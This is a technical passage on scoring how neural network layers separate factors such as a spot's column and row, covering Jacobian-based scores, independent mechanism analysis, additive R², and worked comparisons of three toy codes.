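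A volume of zero means that some small movement of the spot leaves the activations unchanged, at least to a first approximation. When ReLU is applied to the rotated pair, one unit is stuck at zero in the half of the picture where x is greater than y. The tangents there are identical, so the score is 0.5 and the volume is 0. In the other half, both the score and the volume are 1. The average score over the whole picture is about 0.75, which doesn't match the score in either half.

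The volume can also be used to detect a layer that has lost x, because it is 0 there even though the score is 1. But it can't replace the score, because it depends on the lengths of the tangents as well as the angles between them. Two tangents of lengths 2 and 1 at an angle of 30 degrees span the same area as two perpendicular tangents of length 1, and doubling every activation quadruples the area without changing any angle.

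### What a local comparison misses

The score compares a step in x with a step in y at the same position. It never compares steps in x at different positions, such as row 5 and row 20, so it can't show whether the layer uses a consistent direction for x. In the raw picture, the steps in x at those two rows change entirely different pixels, yet the two-sided score is 1 at both positions.

Perpendicular tangents also don't guarantee that a linear probe will work. Suppose two units carry cos(10πx/32) and sin(10πx/32), and two more carry the same functions of y. As the spot crosses the picture, the values of the first pair go round a circle five times. Steps in x and y never affect the same unit, so the score is 1 everywhere. Each of the 32 columns has its own point on the circle, but neighbouring points belong to columns at least 13 apart. A linear regression probe for the column has an R² of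 only about 0.03.

The score can also fall when no information about the factors is lost. If a layer has units x + sy and y, an unpenalised linear probe recovers x and y perfectly for any s, and the layer is factorised by Liang and colleagues' definition. But their score is 0.67 at s = 1. At s = 10, it rises back to 0.90 because the tangent t_y is so long, even though the tangents are less than six degrees apart. The absolute-cosine score falls from 0.29 at s = 1 to 0.005 at s = 10.

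A local score can detect interactions that the variance-based score averages away. For the layer with units x, y and k·x·y, the variance-based score for x was 1 whatever k was. With k = 2 and the spot at x = y = 1, the tangents are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 2), and the Jacobian-based score is 0.6. At the centre, where x = y = 0, it is 1. The average over a grid will be between these values, depending on how far the grid extends from the centre.

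### Independent mechanism analysis

Research on a different problem, independent component analysis (ICA), had already used perpendicular tangents. ICA tries to recover hidden sources from mixtures of them, such as separate voices at a party from several microphone recordings. If the mixing is linear and at most one source has a Gaussian distribution, assuming that the sources are statistically independent is enough to recover them. This assumption isn't enough when the mixing is nonlinear, because other sets of independent variables explain the same data while blending the true sources.

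Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, added an assumption about the mixing function f. They argued that nature doesn't tune the effect of one source to that of another, just as people at a party don't choose where to stand by considering how everyone's voices will combine at the microphones. They formalised this as a requirement that the columns of f's Jacobian be perpendicular. To measure departures from this, they compared the columns' lengths with the volume that the columns span:

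c = Σᵢ log ‖∂f/∂sᵢ‖ − log |det J|

Columns of given lengths span the largest volume when they are perpendicular. The contrast c is 0 in that case and positive otherwise. Rescaling a source or replacing it with any smooth invertible function of itself doesn't change c.

The determinant of J exists only when there are as many outputs as sources. Ghosh, Gresele and colleagues (2023), in *Independent Mechanism Analysis and the Manifold Hypothesis*, replaced the last term with ½ log det(JᵀJ), which also works when there are more outputs. This version therefore applies to a hidden layer, and JᵀJ is the matrix g. For two factors,

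c = log ‖t_x‖ + log ‖t_y‖ − ½ log det g = −log sin θ

The value of c is 0 when the tangents are at 90 degrees and 0.35 when they are at 45 degrees, and it grows without limit as they become parallel. e^(−2c) equals 1 − cos²θ, which is the squared-cosine score from the table.

The contrast also covers any number of factors at once, which pairwise comparisons can't do. In the earlier superposition example, three variables changed the activations of two units in directions 120 degrees apart. Three directions in a plane span no volume, so c is infinite, even though every pair has an absolute-cosine score of 0.5, which looks like partial separation.

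#### What perpendicular columns rule out

Gresele and colleagues proved that their assumption excludes two well-known families of false solutions. The first, the Darmois construction, turns the observed variables one at a time into new variables that are independent of one another but generally blend the true sources. These solutions have a positive contrast if any two of the observed variables are dependent. The second converts each source to a Gaussian distribution, rotates the result and converts it back. They showed that this also gives a positive contrast, but only when the true mixing function is conformal, meaning that it preserves all angles, and the rotation moves at least one non-Gaussian source off the coordinate axes.

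They also tested the contrast on 1,000 random conformal mixtures of two sources. The Darmois solutions their networks learned all had contrasts well above zero. With five and seven sources, networks trained with a penalty on high contrast recovered the true sources better than networks trained without one.

These results don't prove that perpendicular columns identify the sources. Polar coordinates show why such a proof is difficult. If the sources are a distance r and an angle φ, and the observed variables are r cos φ and r sin φ, the columns are perpendicular and c is 0. (If φ is uniform over the full circle, a linear probe for r would have an R² of 0, so this is another case in which perpendicular tangents don't imply linear readability.) Gresele and colleagues point out that for some distributions of r and φ, the observed variables are also independent and Gaussian. Both pairs are then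 independent and act in perpendicular directions, so neither independence nor perpendicularity can show which pair is the true one.

Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022) proved in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that conformal mixing functions are identifiable under mild conditions on the sources' distributions. For the larger class of functions whose Jacobians have perpendicular columns, they proved only local identifiability, which roughly means that the true solution can't be gradually deformed into a false one. Functions that preserve volume aren't even locally identifiable. A constant value of √det g would therefore be much weaker evidence about the factors than perpendicular tangents.

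Requiring the columns to have length 1 as well would make the problem trivial. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) includes a proof that such functions between spaces of equal dimension can only rotate, reflect and shift. The mixing can therefore be nonlinear only if the column lengths can vary.

#### Perpendicular by chance

Ghosh and colleagues also proved a result that matters for wide layers. Take a linear map from d factors to m outputs, and choose the direction for each factor independently and at random. The contrast is then at most δ with probability at least

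1 − exp(2 log d − κ(m − 1)δ²/d²)

where κ is a positive constant and m is much larger than d. As m grows, this probability approaches 1. Ghosh and colleagues present the result as a justification for assuming perpendicular columns, since nature would produce them without any special arrangement. For someone comparing layers, it means that width alone can raise this score, as it can the variance-based one. The average of |cos θ| for two random directions is about √(2/πm), which is 0.10 for 64 units and 0.014 for the 3,136 activations in a convolutional layer of Liang and colleagues' network. With equal lengths, the Jacobian-based scores would be about 0.95 and 0.99.

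Local directions of change can also become less perpendicular as a random network gets deeper. Gresele and colleagues measured the contrast in invertible networks with five inputs, five outputs and random weights, and found that it grew as they increased the number of layers from two to four. Adding width and adding depth can therefore move an untrained network's score in opposite directions, so this score needs an untrained baseline too.

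### Functional orthogonality

Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer went further in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (June 2026), treating perpendicular influence as part of the definition of a factor. They argue that statistical independence is the wrong criterion because distinct properties can be correlated, as hair length and gender are. They claim to prove that perpendicular influence, together with other conditions, makes the factors identifiable up to their order and the scale used for each one, even when the factors are dependent.

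They prove two results that share several conditions. The map from factors to data must be invertible and real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Another condition concerns how the tangents' directions change from place to place. When two maps both explain the data, the directions of the second can be described relative to those of the first. If, at some point, changing the factors one at a time has no effect of any order on these relative directions, then changing several factors together must have no effect either.

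The first result assumes independent factors, at most one of them Gaussian, and a map that remains well behaved at the extremes of the factors' ranges. The second allows dependent factors but requires bounded ranges in which every combination of values can occur. Simon and colleagues illustrate this with the position of a ball on a field. On a rectangular field, horizontal and vertical position meet the requirement, but distance and angle from the centre don't, because the ball can be further from the centre towards a corner than towards a side.

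The proof of the second result compares two maps that explain the same data. Rescaling the factors turns both sets of possible values into cubes, so the function that converts one set of factors into the other maps a cube to a cube. This function must take faces to faces and edges to edges. Along an edge, this forces each direction in one description to match a single direction in the other. At a corner, where edges in every direction meet, changing one factor at a time therefore does not affect the relative directions. The proof needs the extra condition to extend this to joint changes. Because the functions are real-analytic, what holds around one corner then holds throughout the cube.

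The theorems don't apply directly to the networks that Liang and colleagues studied, because ReLU functions have kinks and so aren't real-analytic, and because a training set that leaves out a central block of spots doesn't contain every combination of x and y. Simon and colleagues also ask whether unlabelled data determine the factors, whereas calculating a Jacobian-based score requires already knowing what x and y are. Simon and colleagues describe perpendicular influence as a criterion for what should count as a factor, not as a property to test for in a dataset. Their theorems therefore give no reason to expect that the known factors of a given dataset will have perpendicular tangents in a hidden layer.

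Their experiments used synthetic data whose true maps have perpendicular columns by construction. They trained 720 normalising flows, which are invertible networks that model a probability distribution, on data with three, six or nine factors. Flows without a penalty on the contrast fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Flows with the penalty recovered them much better, and about equally well whether the factors were independent or dependent.

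Another experiment tested whether perpendicularity helps explain why β-VAEs often separate factors. A standard β-VAE adds independent noise to each unit of its code, which earlier theoretical work had linked to perpendicular columns. Simon and colleagues replaced this noise with a more flexible distribution that doesn't favour perpendicularity. The average disentanglement score D fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3dshapes. They call this direct evidence that perpendicularity matters, but the fall in D doesn't show how much the angles between the factors' directions changed. A rotation alone can lower D to 0, and the more flexible noise also removes a pressure towards unit alignment.

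## How far a layer is a sum of one part per factor

Unlike the Jacobian-based score, additive R² tests whether moving a spot from column 5 to column 6 changes the activations in the same way in every row. It measures how well a layer's activations fit the formula

α(x, y) ≈ m + a(x) + b(y)

where m is the mean activation vector, a(x) is a part that depends only on the column, and b(y) is a part that depends only on the row. If the fit is exact, moving from column 5 to column 6 adds a(6) − a(5) in every row. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, prove that the reverse also holds. If changing one factor always has the same effect, whatever the values of the others, the activations are a sum of parts.

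### Recovering the parts by averaging

To find a(x), the experimenter averages the activations over all the spots in column x and subtracts m. The row parts cancel, because every row occurs equally often in the column. Averaging along each row gives b(y) in the same way. Trager and colleagues prove that on a complete grid these averages give the closest additive approximation, in squared distance, to any set of activation vectors. The score is then

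R² = 1 − Σ‖α(x, y) − m − a(x) − b(y)‖² / Σ‖α(x, y) − m‖²

with both sums running over all the combinations. With more factors, each one contributes its own part.

Take again the layer with units x, y and k·x·y, where x and y are −1 or 1. Without the interaction (k = 0), the parts reproduce all four activation vectors and the score is 1. With k = 1, the mean is zero, the part for "right" is (1, 0, 0) and the part for "high" is (0, 1, 0):

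| Spot | Activations | Sum of parts | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, low | (−1, −1, 1) | (−1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |
| Left, high | (−1, 1, −1) | (−1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Right, low | (1, −1, −1) | (1, −1, 0) | (0, 0, −1) |
| Right, high | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) |

The remainders have a total squared length of 4 and the activations 12, so R² is 0.67. In general, R² is 2/(2 + k²), which falls to 0.33 at k = 2. For every k, the variance-based factorisation score is 1 and a linear probe fitted on all four spots recovers x perfectly.

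Real models have interactions of this kind. Trager and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which turns each image or caption into a vector called an embedding. In "green house", the noun changes what "green" means. They found a part for each word by averaging the embeddings of captions with several colours and objects, then gave an image generator the sum of the parts for "green" and "house". In the resulting pictures, "green" meant the colour.

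They also tested how using a sum of parts affects accuracy when CLIP classifies images by adjective and object. CLIP normally compares each image with a separate caption for every adjective–object pair, which takes 28,175 vectors on the MIT-States dataset. When each caption's vector was replaced with the sum of an adjective part and an object part, 360 parts in all, CLIP named both correctly for 11.5 per cent of images, up from 7.7 per cent. On a dataset of shoes, the same change lowered accuracy from 12.4 to 10.8 per cent.

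#### What a score of 1 allows

The parts can be any vectors, so additive R² does not depend on how a factor's values are arranged or on the angle between factors. If a layer places the columns on a circle in one plane and the rows along a separate line, it scores 1, although a linear probe for the column reaches only 0.61. A layer with the two units x + y and x + 0.9y, where x is the column and y the row, also scores 1, although its directions for x and y are three degrees apart. A layer that has lost x and kept y scores 1 too, because all the column parts are zero.

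A low score can also be hard to interpret, because scores depend on the size of the grid. Four independent random vectors from a normal distribution have an average additive R² of 2/3 on a two-by-two grid, since the parts account for two of the three dimensions in which four centred points can vary. For N combinations, with nᵢ values of factor i, the average is Σ(nᵢ − 1)/(N − 1), which is only 0.06 on the 32 by 32 grid. An additive code on this grid spans at most 63 dimensions (one for the mean and 31 for each factor), however many units the layer has.

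#### Grids with gaps

Averaging gives wrong results when combinations are missing. Suppose a layer has units x and y, each −1 or 1, and the data contain no spot at the upper right. The average for "right" is then (1, −1) and the average for "left" is (−1, 0). Their difference is (2, −1), but a horizontal move adds (2, 0), so part of the row's effect has been counted as the column's.

Fitting all the parts together by least squares avoids this, provided the observed combinations link every value to the rest. But with exactly 63 linked combinations on the 32 by 32 grid, the fit is perfect whatever the layer contains, so the parts have to be tested by predicting activations for combinations that the fit didn't use. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly by reconstructing embeddings for unseen combinations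 of attributes.

### Projection and whitening

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) measured additive R² in large pretrained image models after adjusting the embeddings in two ways.

They first trained a linear classifier for each factor, with one weight vector per factor value, and projected the embeddings onto the span of all these vectors. A pretrained model may encode much that a dataset's labels don't cover, and without the projection this would make the embeddings look less additive. But the projection can also hide a real interaction. In the layer with units x, y and k·x·y, classifiers trained on all four spots use only the first two units. Projecting removes the third, and additive R² rises to 1 whatever k is. The projected score therefore measures additivity only in the part of the embedding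 that the classifiers use.

They then whitened the projected embeddings, rescaling every principal component to a variance of 1. After whitening, additive R² is the plain average of the components' scores, so a few high-variance components can't dominate it. Suppose one unit carries 10x and another carries x·y. The raw score is 0.99 because nearly all the variance is in the first unit. The whitened score is 0.5, the average of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second. Uselis and colleagues give a two-factor example in which the embedding contains no information about the second factor, yet the raw score is 0.991. Whitening lowers it to 0.564.

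Whitening leaves a score of 1 unchanged, but it can exaggerate tiny departures from additivity. If a layer has units x, y and 0.01·x·y, the raw score is above 0.999 and the whitened score is 0.67. Projecting before whitening would remove this interaction, but not noise in directions that the classifiers use.

Whitening also removes information about angles. In the layer with units x + y and x + 0.9y, the directions for x and y are nearly parallel, but whitening makes them perpendicular. Uselis and colleagues therefore measured the angles between factors in the unadjusted embeddings.

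### A theorem about generalisation

Uselis and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a model that generalises to all unseen combinations must have additive embeddings with perpendicular parts. The theorem concerns k factors with two values each. The network that produces the embeddings stays fixed, and gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss trains a linear readout for each factor, using only some of the 2ᵏ combinations. There are three requirements:

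- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, some region of the embedding space makes the readouts predict that combination.
- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted set of combinations, the readouts classify every combination correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets give the same probabilities for every input.

Transferability implies divisibility, but Uselis and colleagues list divisibility separately because it sets a minimum number of dimensions. The theorem holds for two choices of permitted sets. The first is every set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half the grid (513 of 1,024 combinations with ten factors). The second is every set made of one central combination and the k combinations that differ from it in a single factor (11 of 1,024 with ten factors).

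If all three requirements hold, each embedding is a sum of one part per factor, and the difference between one factor's two parts is perpendicular to the difference between any other factor's two parts.

#### How the proof works

When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent on this loss turns the readout towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest training points on both sides. At that boundary, the readout's weight vector is parallel to the shortest line between the two classes, where each class includes all weighted averages of its points.

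In a training set made of a central combination and its k neighbours, only one combination has the other value of factor i, so it must lie on the margin. With a suitable centre, any combination can be that one, and stability requires the boundary to be the same for every centre. Every combination therefore lies exactly on one of two parallel planes, and changing the other factors doesn't alter the readout's score for factor i.

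Uselis and colleagues then show that the shortest line between the classes joins the lone point to its partner, the combination that differs from it only in factor i. If the nearest point were a mixture of several combinations, the readout scores for the other factors would be inconsistent when the two partners swapped roles. Switching factor i therefore always adds or subtracts the same vector, so the embeddings are additive. This vector is parallel to the readout weights for factor i. Switching factor j leaves the score for factor i unchanged, so the vector for j must be perpendicular to the weights for i.

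Conversely, if the embeddings are additive with perpendicular parts, gradient descent produces the same correct readouts from any permitted set. Only 2ᵏ⁻¹ pairs of combinations differ in factor i alone, so a set of 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations must include both members of at least one pair. The members of that pair are as close together as the two classes can be, and they determine the boundary.

#### The minimum number of dimensions

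Linear readouts for k factors need an embedding of at least k dimensions, however many values each factor has. If each factor has two values, each readout divides the space with one flat boundary, and the boundaries must create a region for each of the 2ᵏ combinations. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three binary factors have eight combinations. If each factor has its own axis, k dimensions are enough, so the 1,024 spot positions need only two.

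This bound applies only when every combination can occur and the readout is linear, so it is not contradicted by the superposition example of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, which has more variables than dimensions.

### How much depends on stability

Stability is the least realistic of the requirements. Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation and suggest relaxing it in future work. To show what can happen without it, they construct embeddings that linear readouts classify perfectly but whose additive R² is between 0.32 and 0.83. These examples drop more than stability, because they assume only that suitable readouts exist for the whole grid, not that readouts trained on a few combinations transfer to the rest.

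Two small examples isolate its effect. In both, there are two binary factors, and the readouts train on any three of the four combinations.

Suppose a layer has two units, x + 0.4y and y, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The layer is perfectly additive, but its directions for x and y are 68 degrees apart. Maximum-margin readouts for both factors correctly classify whichever combination of x and y is left out of training. However, the angle of the boundary for x can differ by about 22 degrees depending on which combination is left out, so stability fails. Transferability alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the parts are perpendicular.

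The earlier example has units x, y and k·x·y, with x and y equal to −1 or 1. For each training set, the maximum-margin readouts classify the missing combination correctly whenever k² is less than ½. At k = 0.5, the additive R² is 0.89 and transfer still succeeds, but the missing spot is only a third as far from the boundary as the training spots. At k² = ½, where transfer starts to fail, the additive R² is 0.8. In this family of codes, transfer succeeds only if the activations are roughly additive, and they must be exactly additive if transfer must also be stable.

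The stability requirement also depends on the scale of the readouts. When a flat boundary separates the classes, continued training makes the weights grow without bound, and the probabilities approach 0 or 1. In the limit, any two readouts that classify every combination correctly give the same probabilities on the grid. The proof avoids this by scaling each readout so that the nearest training points score 1 or −1, and by requiring agreement throughout the embedding space.

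The theorem also treats the embeddings as fixed while the readouts train on different sets, whereas a real network usually learns its embeddings once from a single dataset. It doesn't cover factors with more than two values, such as the spot's column. For those, Uselis and colleagues show that additive parts are enough to construct correct readouts, but not that gradient descent would find those readouts. Because the theorem concerns classification, it doesn't imply that the hidden layers of a network that draws pictures must be additive.

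### Pretrained image models

Uselis and colleagues surveyed three families of image models. CLIP and SigLIP learn from images with captions, and DINO learns from images alone. They used three datasets with known factors. Their version of dSprites had 180,000 images that varied in six factors, and their version of MPI3D had 64,800 images that varied in seven. PUG-Animal has 39,168 computer-generated images that combine 68 animals with 64 backgrounds, three sizes and three textures.

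After projection and whitening, the models' additive R² was about 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baselines. The ranges overlap slightly, but every model scored above the baseline on its dataset. Since whitening weights the components equally, the parts explain on average about half of the variance in each direction that the classifiers use. The remaining variance is spread over many directions. Uselis and colleagues take this to mean that the remaining variance has no particular structure, but many small interactions could produce the same pattern.

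To measure angles, they subtracted each factor's average part and took the absolute cosine between the remaining vectors. The average was about 0.09 to 0.12 for vectors from different factors and 0.53 to 0.55 for vectors from the same factor. In an untrained network, the average between factors was 0.32, so training seems to make the factors more nearly perpendicular. But the factors are still further from perpendicular than random directions, which have an average absolute cosine of 0.02 to 0.04 in spaces with 384 to 1,280 dimensions, like these embeddings.

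The parts for an ordered factor, such as size or position, usually lay in very few dimensions. In one CLIP-type model, a single direction captured at least 95 per cent of the variance among the parts for the six sizes in dSprites.

#### The link with unseen combinations

For the main comparison, Uselis and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 10 per cent of the combinations in each dataset and tested them on held-out combinations. Models with higher additive R² generally classified the unseen combinations more accurately. A randomly initialised CLIP-type network had both low additive R² and low accuracy. The relationship held for training shares from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent, although it flattened where accuracy was near its maximum.

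The relationship also appeared when the weight vectors came from CLIP's own text encoder, using captions such as "a picture of a small object", so it doesn't depend on training new classifiers. One of these tests used ImageNet-AO, a set of pictures, each labelled with an adjective and a noun. Many of the 6,400 possible pairs of 80 adjectives and 80 nouns had no picture, so Uselis and colleagues recovered the parts by least squares.

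These results are weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. The projection uses the same weight vectors whose accuracy the experiment measures, so better weight vectors could raise both the accuracy and the score, by classifying more accurately and by selecting directions with less noise. Additivity may also be one of several things that improve together in stronger models. The untrained network shows that architecture alone doesn't produce high scores, but this comparison doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

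Experiments that train networks from scratch come closer to a causal test. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied how many values two factors had and how many combinations of them appeared in training. A greater variety of combinations improved accuracy on unseen combinations, but more images of the same combinations didn't. At moderate diversity, the networks' features distinguished the factor values but weren't additive. Features were additive only at high diversity. The paper also proves that when features are additive, seeing each value in two combinations is enough for perfect generalisation. But the experiments varied the data, not additivity itself, so diversity could also have improved accuracy in other ways.

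### Applying the score at every layer

The survey of pretrained models covers only their final embeddings. The averages are easy to compute at other layers too, using the same complete grid of images and the same way of flattening or pooling the activations for every layer, but the two adjustments are harder to apply there.

Whitening can make the score meaningless in a wide layer. Some layers of Liang and colleagues' network have 3,136 activations, but the activation vectors for the 784 one-spot pictures span at most 783 dimensions after centring. If they span all 783, whitening spreads the variance equally over every possible pattern across the pictures. With 28 columns and 28 rows, additive R² is then exactly 54/783, or about 0.07, whatever the layer encodes. The experimenter therefore has to reduce the number of dimensions before whitening, or report the raw score.

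Projection requires new classifiers at each layer, and their quality can change with depth. With only two regression probes, one predicting x as a number and one predicting y, the projection keeps just two directions. The better the probes are, the closer those directions come to carrying x and y alone, and additive R² would then largely repeat the probe results. Using one weight vector for each column and each row keeps more of the layer but can still remove interactions, so a plot against depth should show the score with and without projection. The plot should also include the same measurements on untrained copies of the network and a separate curve for the angles between factors.

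Guo and colleagues measured additive structure in every layer of a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The structure became stronger in the deeper layers but weakened in the final one, so measuring only the final layer would have missed the peak.

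## Three codes for two factors, scored by every tool

Liang and colleagues' network receives a spot's column and row as separate inputs and must draw the spot. Three simple codes show what each score would be if a layer kept the two coordinates apart, stored every position separately, or already held the finished picture.

All three codes describe a spot on a grid of 28 columns and 28 rows, which has 784 possible positions. Unless stated otherwise, the grid wraps, so column 28 is next to column 1 and no position is special.

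- **Code A** has one unit for each column and one for each row, 56 in all. A spot at (5, 20) switches on the unit for column 5 and the unit for row 20. This is one of the input formats that Liang and colleagues tried.
- **Code B** has one unit for each combination, 784 in all, and a spot switches on exactly one of them. It is a pure lookup table, in which the entry for (5, 20) is no more similar to the entry for (5, 21) than to any other. The picture of a one-pixel spot from earlier sections is the same code with its units laid out in a square.
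- **Code C** is a perfectly drawn blurred spot. The brightness of pixel (i, j) is exp(−[(i − x)² + (j − y)²]/2), a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pixel in each direction.

Codes B and C have the same structure, so we can work out most of the scores for both at once. Each column x has a profile u_x, a list of 28 numbers scaled to length 1, and each row y has a similar profile u_y. The activation of unit (i, j) is u_x(i) · u_y(j), up to an overall scale. In code B, u_x is 1 at position x and 0 elsewhere, and in code C it is a bell curve centred on x.

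The relevant quantity is how much the profiles of different columns overlap. In code B they don't overlap. In code C, the inner product of two profiles d columns apart is e^(−d²/4), which is 0.78 for neighbours and 0.02 at a distance of four. Let m be the average overlap over all pairs of columns, including each column paired with itself. For B, m is 1/28, or about 0.036. For C, one column's overlaps with all 28 columns add up to 3.545, so m is 0.127.

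### Probes that have seen every combination

A linear probe can decode the column perfectly from all three codes if its training set includes every combination. For A, the weight on each column unit is the column's number and the weights on the row units are zero. For B, the weight on the unit for (x, y) is x, so the probe stores the column number separately for each of the 784 combinations.

For C, the experimenter can weight each pixel by its column number. A spot is symmetrical about its centre, so the weighted sum is x times the spot's total brightness, and dividing by that brightness, about 6.28, gives x. This works only if the spot is clear of the edges. If the grid doesn't wrap and a spot sits on column 28, half of its bell curve falls outside the picture and the same weights give 19.2 instead of 28. An unpenalised probe could correct for this with different weights, because the 784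 pictures are linearly independent.

A ridge penalty doesn't reveal the lookup table either. With standardised units and λ = 100, R² on the full grid is 0.99 for both A and B.

### Factorisation scores

For A, the principal-component version of the variance-based score is 1, because horizontal movement changes only the column units and vertical movement changes only the row units.

For B and C, averaging over the columns replaces the profile u_x with the average profile ū, which is flat on a wrapping grid. Each row then becomes a uniform stripe, and sideways movement has no component along any stripe, as in the earlier one-pixel example. Both codes therefore score 1 at any threshold. On a grid that doesn't wrap, the edges cut off part of the blurred spot, but this lowers C's score by only about 0.002.

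The Jacobian-based score is also 1 for all three. For A and B, horizontal and vertical movements change different units in the two-sided estimate. For C, g_xy is a product of two terms, one for each coordinate, and each term is the overlap between a bell curve and its own slope. The slope has opposite signs at equal distances on either side of the centre, so each term cancels to zero. If the grid doesn't wrap, g_xy is nonzero only where the edges of the picture cut the spot off both horizontally and vertically. For a spot centred on a corner pixel, the score is 0.87.

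Liang and colleagues also describe a way to judge mixing from the similarity between pairs of inputs. They write the similarity function as a sum of terms, each the product of a part for x and a part for y, and treat more terms as more mixing. If we use the inner product of two activation vectors as their similarity, B and C need one term. A needs two, because its similarity is 1 for a shared column plus 1 for a shared row. By this count, the lookup table is less mixed than the code with separate units.

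### One formula with two answers

The covariance version of the variance-based score compares how the units vary together when x changes with how they vary together when y changes. To get the covariance matrix for y, the experimenter can either compute the covariance over y at each of the 28 values of x and average the matrices, or average the activations over x and compute a single covariance from the 28 averages.

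The result for code B depends on this choice. Averaging over x first leaves only the 28 stripes. They vary in 27 dimensions, all perpendicular to every horizontal movement, so the score is 1.

If we compute the covariances first, the matrix includes the vertical movements in every column. Each of the 28 columns has 27 independent differences between rows, which gives 756 dimensions with equal variance. Horizontal movements also have equal variance in 756 dimensions, and the two sets share 27 × 27 = 729 dimensions. The fraction in the formula is then 729/756, or 27/28, so the score is 1/28, about 0.04.

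For any code with the product structure of B and C, the score with covariances first is

m² / (mean squared overlap)

For code B, the mean squared overlap is 1/28, so the score is again 1/28. For code C, the overlap is 0.0895, so the score is 0.18. Code A scores 1 either way.

The layer with units x, y and k·x·y from earlier sections shows the same split. Its score is 1 if averaging comes first and 1/(1 + k⁴) if computing the covariances comes first, which is 0.06 at k = 2. The second order makes the score sensitive to interactions that averaging removes.

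Lindsey and Issa don't state which order they used. They write in their methods that they measured the two matrices by varying the parameters "in the same fashion as above". In the procedure described above that phrase, they average over the chosen factor before looking for the other factors' directions, so averaging first is the more natural reading. In their reply to the reviewers, they describe how they compare the two matrices but not how they compute the second. Anyone who wants scores comparable with theirs should take the order from the analysis code released with the paper, and anyone reporting new scores should state the order.

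### Additive R²

Code A is constructed as the sum of a column part and a row part, so its additive R² is 1. For B and C, the score can be derived from m in four steps.

1. Every activation vector has length 1, and the mean vector has squared length m², so the total variance is 1 − m².
2. The average over column x, minus the overall mean, is (u_x(i) − ū(i)) · ū(j). The squared length of u_x − ū is 1 − m and that of ū is m, so the column parts account for a variance of m(1 − m).
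3. The row parts account for the same amount.
4. Dividing the sum of the two by the total gives

R² = 2m(1 − m) / (1 − m²) = 2m / (1 + m)

For B this is 2/29, or 0.07. For C it is 0.22.

The quantity m is also the cosine between the changes in the activations when the same horizontal step, say from column 5 to column 6, is taken in two rows, averaged over all pairs of rows. In A the changes are identical in every row. In B the changes in different rows are perpendicular, because they involve different units. In C the cosine is e^(−d²/4) for rows d apart, so the changes are nearly parallel in neighbouring rows and nearly perpendicular four rows apart. Neither the principal-component version nor the Jacobian-based score makes this comparison.

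#### What the adjustments do to the score

Projection and whitening, the two adjustments that Uselis and colleagues apply, would hide much of the difference between these codes. Suppose an experimenter trains one classifier per column and one per row on code B, the lookup table, using every combination. By symmetry, the weights for a column are the same in every row, so projecting the activations onto the weight vectors leaves only vertical and horizontal stripes. These stripes are additive, so the projected score is 1. The same happens with code C. Training the classifiers on only 10 per cent of the combinations, as Uselis and colleagues do in their main comparison, is a much harder test for a lookup table because about 706 of the 784 units get no weight.

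Whitening removes the blur that distinguishes C from B. The additive R² of C falls from 0.22 to 0.07, the value the previous section gave for whitened wide layers, and C, the correctly drawn picture, becomes indistinguishable from B, the lookup table. A's score stays at 1.

#### A connection with invariance

On a complete grid with two factors, additive R² is also the sum of two scores that Lindsey and Issa calculate. Their invariance to x is the share of the total variance that remains after averaging over x, which is the row part's share. Their invariance to y is the column part's share.

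For B and C, each invariance is m/(1 + m), which is 0.03 for B and 0.11 for C. For A, both are 0.5. An experimenter who has measured both invariances can therefore add them to check for a lookup table without measuring anything else. If they read the low values for B individually, they would infer only that the layer is sensitive to both coordinates.

### Withholding a block

Now suppose the probe's training set leaves out every spot in columns 15 to 26 of rows 15 to 26. This removes 144 combinations and leaves 640. Each of the 12 columns still appears in the other 16 rows.

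With a small penalty, a ridge probe on code A reaches an R² close to 1 in the block, because the unit for column 20 is on in 16 training examples and behaves the same way in the withheld rows.

On code B the probe fails as it did on the one-pixel picture earlier, predicting the average training column, 13.15, for every spot in the block. Its root-mean-square error is 8.1 columns, and R² is about −4.5. R² was 0 in the earlier example only because the block was in the centre of the grid, so its average column matched the training average.

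Code C performs between the other two codes near the border of the block and fails in the middle. A spot in column 15 overlaps strongly with training spots in column 14, so the probe has useful weights on many of its pixels. At (20, 20), the nearest training spots are six pixels away and light that pixel to at most e^(−18), or about 15 billionths of full brightness. The ridge probe therefore has almost no weight there and predicts a value near the training average. With an extremely small penalty, it could amplify the faint light, but any noise in the activations would swamp the result.

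The standard procedure for probes divides each unit by its standard deviation in the training data. This makes matters worse here because it multiplies the pixel at (20, 20) by more than 60 million. When a test spot fully lights that pixel, the probe's prediction can land far outside the picture. In code B the standard deviation is zero, so the division is impossible. The experimenter should set a minimum standard deviation, or skip standardisation when the units already share a scale, as pixels do.

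### The scores side by side

The table gives all the scores on the wrapping grid, except that the spots for C's first probe score are clear of the edges.

| Score | A: separate units | B: lookup table | C: drawn spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe R², all combinations in training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ridge probe inside a withheld block | works | fails | fails away from the border |
| Variance-based, principal components | 1 | 1 | 1 |
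| Variance-based, covariance, averaging first | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance-based, covariance, covariances first | 1 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| Jacobian-based | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Additive R² | 1 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Invariance to each coordinate | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

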